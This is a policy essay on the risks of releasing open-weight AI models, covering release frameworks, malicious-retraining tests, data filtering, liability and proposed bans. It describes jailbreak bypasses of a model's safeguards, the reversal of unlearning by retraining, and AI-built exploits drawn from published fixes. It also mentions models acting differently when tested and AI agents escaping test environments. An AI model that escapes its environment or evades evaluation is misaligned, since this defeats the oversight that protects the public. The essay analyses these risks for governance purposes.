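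The history of Unix offers some evidence that outside scrutiny helps, since licensed sites found and corrected faults together without AT&T's help. But a researcher who finds a fault in a model can seldom trace it to particular weights, as a Unix programmer could trace one to a line of source code. The Unix sites also had a reason to install fixes, because they wanted their computers to work, whereas someone who means harm will not install an update that makes a model refuse his requests. Mcmurchie (2026) similarly argues in *You can't patch yesterday's AI* that better safety methods do nothing about dangerous models already in circulation.

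Publishing a security fix can even help attackers. Mozilla publishes fixes for its Firefox web browser before it ships them to users. In an experiment reported in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, worked out the flaws from these fixes and built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, using about $1,000 of computing. Unix sites mostly exchanged their fixes with other licence holders, which gave outsiders less to study. The experiment is a good reason to ship fixes faster but not to stop publishing them, since defenders read them too.

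### A framework for releasing open models

In November 2026 Z.ai and Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organisation, proposed a way to decide which weights to publish. To write the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) started from an earlier framework for all advanced models and looked for every step that assumed the developer stays in control. The new framework covers only open models whose abilities in risky areas come close to the best available. It is voluntary, and Z.ai sells the kind of model it covers.

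#### Identifying risks and setting thresholds

The first stage is to list the ways publishing a model makes harm more likely. Tse and colleagues include the loss of monitoring, the ease of removing safeguards and the difficulty of labelling AI-made content. They also include accidents, because a flaw in one popular model passes into the many products built on it. They leave out the risk that humans lose control of an AI system because, they say, there is no substantial evidence that open release increases it.

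The second stage is to decide how much risk is too much. The developer considers where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do once modified, and how well society could withstand the harm. An ability that would be acceptable in a hosted model can be too dangerous in an open one. This seems right, but the framework has no numbers for combining the four considerations, only "holistic judgment", so two developers could apply it to the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

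The most detailed work has been on who might misuse a model. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and organisations with resources like the developer's. They warn against judging each group separately, because a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, wants developers to describe the attacker before they run any tests, much as medical researchers register a trial before collecting data. He uses six attributes:

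- technical sophistication
- prior knowledge of the field
- organisational capacity
- operational infrastructure
- money
- time

A test that gives a novice one afternoon to misuse a model can make it look safe even though a well-funded group could misuse it given a year. Developers of hosted models face the same problem, but they can tighten their safeguards if they underestimated the attacker.

#### Testing before release

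The third stage is analysis, which mainly requires developers to attack their own models. Ordinary tests show what a model does as released. To learn what malicious users could make it do, testers have to retrain it for harmful purposes and measure the result.

OpenAI tested retrained versions of gpt-oss before it released the weights in August 2025. According to Zhang, the larger gpt-oss model came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge, and OpenAI concluded that releasing the model could add somewhat to the risk. Bengio and colleagues note that the retrained versions still fell short of the level OpenAI counts as high risk.

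Developers usually ask how much risk a release adds beyond what people can already get elsewhere, which they call the marginal risk. If an equally capable model is already free to download, another adds little. But Bengio and colleagues point out that many small additions can add up to a large one, so each release in a series might look acceptable while the total risk keeps growing.

Tests can also miss problems, and some models now behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, telling Canadian legislators that tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". This is tolerable for a hosted model, because the developer can keep looking for problems after release, but the developer of an open-weight model has to decide whether to release it based on the tests alone.

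#### Deciding whether to publish

At the fourth stage the developer puts the model in one of three zones:

- Green: the risk is acceptable even for copies that somebody has modified to do harm, and the developer publishes the weights.
- Yellow: the risk is tolerable only with extra precautions, so the developer releases the model in steps, or only to vetted users.
- Red: the model has crossed a line that the developer set in advance, and the developer suspends the release.

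Tse and colleagues offer GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August 2026, as an example of a careful release. ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) described the first release as limited to trusted partners. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) adds that vetted security partners evaluated the model for two weeks before Z.ai published the weights under a licence with few conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register for their strongest hacking models and have set no date for ending this requirement.

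Anthropic judged the same release much more harshly. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to bypass the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose the tests, so the comparison deserves some caution. The percentages also matter less because a determined attacker could have retrained even a well-guarded open model. Better safeguards would still have been worthwhile, mainly for stopping casual misuse.

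Two weeks is also very little time for defenders. With the illustrative rates in Commey's model of delay, a head start of that length would be enough to get protection in place in about 9 per cent of cases. Some defenders had longer, because Anthropic gave selected organisations its Mythos Preview model in April, more than four months before anyone could download GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues write that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software with Mythos Preview. But only invited organisations had the model, and finding a flaw does not mean that every user has installed the correction.

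#### Keeping dangerous material out of training

The fifth stage is mitigation. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper et al., 2026) sorts safeguards by when they act, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. The early ones matter most for open-weight models, because users can delete a filter that checks their requests but cannot switch on an ability the model never learned.

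Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful examples from the training data can be ten times more effective against malicious retraining than adding defences afterwards. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which removing such data did not reduce performance on unrelated tasks. Preserving performance on related tasks is harder, since much of what helps an attacker also helps a defender. A user can also supply the missing information, for instance by giving the model documents to read. Researchers don't yet know which training material produces which ability.

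Constantin reported that removing hacking data from Moonshot's commercial model Kimi K3.1 Pro cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Kimi K3 had scored 33 per cent, so the removal prevented about a sixth of the improvement over it (9.5 of 57.5 points). Much hacking skill probably comes from general programming skill, which no developer wants to remove. Data removal may work better for dangerous specialised knowledge that ordinary users seldom need.

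The alternatives are weaker. "Unlearning" tries to erase knowledge from a finished model, but Tse and colleagues say it has mostly just hidden it. Researchers have restored the knowledge by retraining the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Another idea is to confine a dangerous ability to one part of the model and withhold that part at release, but so far this has worked only at small scale.

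#### Who answers for a copy

Open-weight models raise the question of who is responsible for a model after its developer releases it. Under the EU's rules, someone who modifies a model significantly takes on a developer's duties. Gomes argues in *The Open Weight Paradox* that this rule misses small changes, and a small change is enough to remove a model's safeguards. A regulator could reply that removing safeguards changes the model's systemic risk, which the rules count as a significant modification, but the regulator would still have to find the person who removed them.

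Tse and colleagues therefore look to the companies between developers and users, including cloud companies that run models for customers and model libraries such as Hugging Face. Libraries can remove copies modified to do harm. Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual users but not motivated ones, who can find the file elsewhere. Restrictions on the original model also tend to disappear when someone uploads an altered copy.

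Safety duties may be better placed on cloud companies, because the largest models need so much hardware that most people use them through a host. A host can check who its customers are and watch for abuse, much as the developer of a closed model does. Gomes would go further and make hosts liable for running models that have not passed a check built into the chips. That rule would cover large operations but not a small group with its own machines.

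### A safe harbour in exchange for open releases

The frontier labs have asked Congress for protection from antitrust suits when they cooperate on safety. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, an October 2026 proposal by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, would grant it only to labs that publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. Gupta, Fuller and Speer argue that developers now choose Chinese models partly because American releases are too irregular to plan around.

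Like the 1956 settlement, the bargain offers legal relief in exchange for a duty to share. But a lab could decline it, and a lab that accepted would have to share the product itself, not just patents and manufacturing information.

For oversight, the best part of the proposal is the independent evaluation, which no American law now requires before a developer publishes weights. The schedule is the weak part, because a lab that must release a model by a certain date will press for a favourable result, and an evaluator cannot correct a mistake after release. The proposal would be safer if a failed evaluation cancelled the release and the lab kept its protection, because otherwise labs would have a reason to hide bad results.

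In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) proposes that the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards for performance and safety, and pay only on delivery. He also suggests that agencies prefer secure American open models when they buy, and that frontier labs sell the right to distil their models. All of this depends on a reliable test of whether a safeguard survives retraining, but Tse and colleagues regard such tests as an unsolved problem.

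### If the rules bind only hosted models

The US pre-release review exempts open models, so the government can test a capability in a closed model and the same capability can appear a few months later in an open model that nobody had to test. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) concludes more generally that current rules are not equipped for models that nobody can withdraw after release.

Such rules would still do some good. The strongest abilities appear first in hosted models, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. During those months the rules would cover the most dangerous systems that anyone can buy. But they can't keep the worst users on hosted models. Someone who is refused by a hosted model, or loses his account, can switch to an open model once one is good enough for his purpose.

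Tse and colleagues suggest monitoring abuse on hosted services to learn how people probably misuse open copies. This monitoring would become less informative if serious abusers moved to open copies, because the hosts' records would show mostly clumsy attempts. Officials may then think the problem is smaller than it is.

Rules based on what a model can do would avoid some of this. A developer would face the same tests before publishing weights as before opening a hosted service. The EU already requires this for the most powerful models. Cloud companies would have the same duties whichever model they ran. Nobody could monitor private copies, but fewer people would have a reason to make them.

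#### Could a government ban open weights?

*Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. An American ban could probably stop American labs from publishing weights, if it survived a First Amendment challenge. It could also stop American libraries from distributing the files and American cloud companies from running them.

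A ban could not remove copies that people already hold or stop a Chinese library from offering new ones. At eight bits each, the 320 billion parameters of GLM-5.3 take up about 320 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive that customs officers would have little chance of finding. A ban would work better against the very largest models, because running them requires a data centre, which is hard to hide.

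The ban would therefore fall most heavily on people who obey the law, including the safety researchers and defenders who gain most from open weights. Hedlin adds that the United States would lose influence over how safe the world's open models are. He thinks a shared standard with China would be easier to negotiate if both countries had open models to regulate. If only China had them, it might see American proposals as an attempt to hold back its industry.

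### How much open weights matter to oversight

Toh and Jain regard unrestricted release of the most capable models as the central failure of control, and would make them available only to vetted organisations. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* adds that many open developers build in few guardrails. There is already evidence of harm. Stephen Casper's talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* cites the Internet Watch Foundation's finding that people who make sexual abuse images of children prefer open models, because these run offline where nobody can moderate them.

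Lambert (2026) gives the best reply in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. Safety advocates had warned in April that a model like Mythos would be a disaster in the wrong hands. GLM-5.3 reached roughly that level, but more than a month after Z.ai published its weights, Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed. He argues that a flaw alone is not enough for an attack, because several other things also have to go right.

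He became less confident in late October, after a run of serious vulnerabilities that some people called "Black October", and wrote that he was "nervous" about his position. The events of that month are not decisive evidence for either side. The Next Web reported that security researchers had found the flaws in PHP, a language that runs much of the web, using hosted models from OpenAI and Google. The lack of public evidence is also less meaningful than it looks, because nobody can see what people do with private copies. An attacker who used GLM-5.3 at home would leave no record with Z.ai.

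Others value open weights because they keep a few companies from controlling AI. Tse and colleagues argue that open release spreads the ability to build, test and govern AI beyond a small set of countries and laboratories. It also protects users when a government shuts off a hosted model, as happened in June 2026. But a downloaded model is of limited use without the chips to run it, and users can download the next one only if its developer chooses to publish it, which Alibaba did not do with Qwen4-Max. Open weights probably do more to stop a company from overcharging or cutting off its customers than to stop it from having the most powerful system.

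In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) worries more about the most powerful AI systems inside the frontier labs than about any open model. He fears that these systems will improve their successors until nobody can contain them. He writes that today's open models are too weak to do this and that their developers lack the computing power. He discloses that he works for a company that serves open models, but his argument doesn't depend on that. ChinaTechNews reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic had both revealed cases of AI agents escaping from test environments. Developers can withdraw a hosted model only if they notice the problem and still control the system.

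Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* also takes a fairly relaxed view, arguing that if the leading labs learn to make their models safe, they will have about six months to warn everyone before open models reach the same level. This depends on the labs succeeding and on open models staying about that far behind.

But misuse is a danger even without runaway improvement, because it requires only a capable model and a person with bad intentions. Stopping frontier development, as danielms proposes, would also make open weights more important. If the labs stopped and the open developers did not, the open models would catch up within months and then become the frontier. A stop would have to bind open developers too, in both China and the United States, and take effect before they published anything too dangerous.
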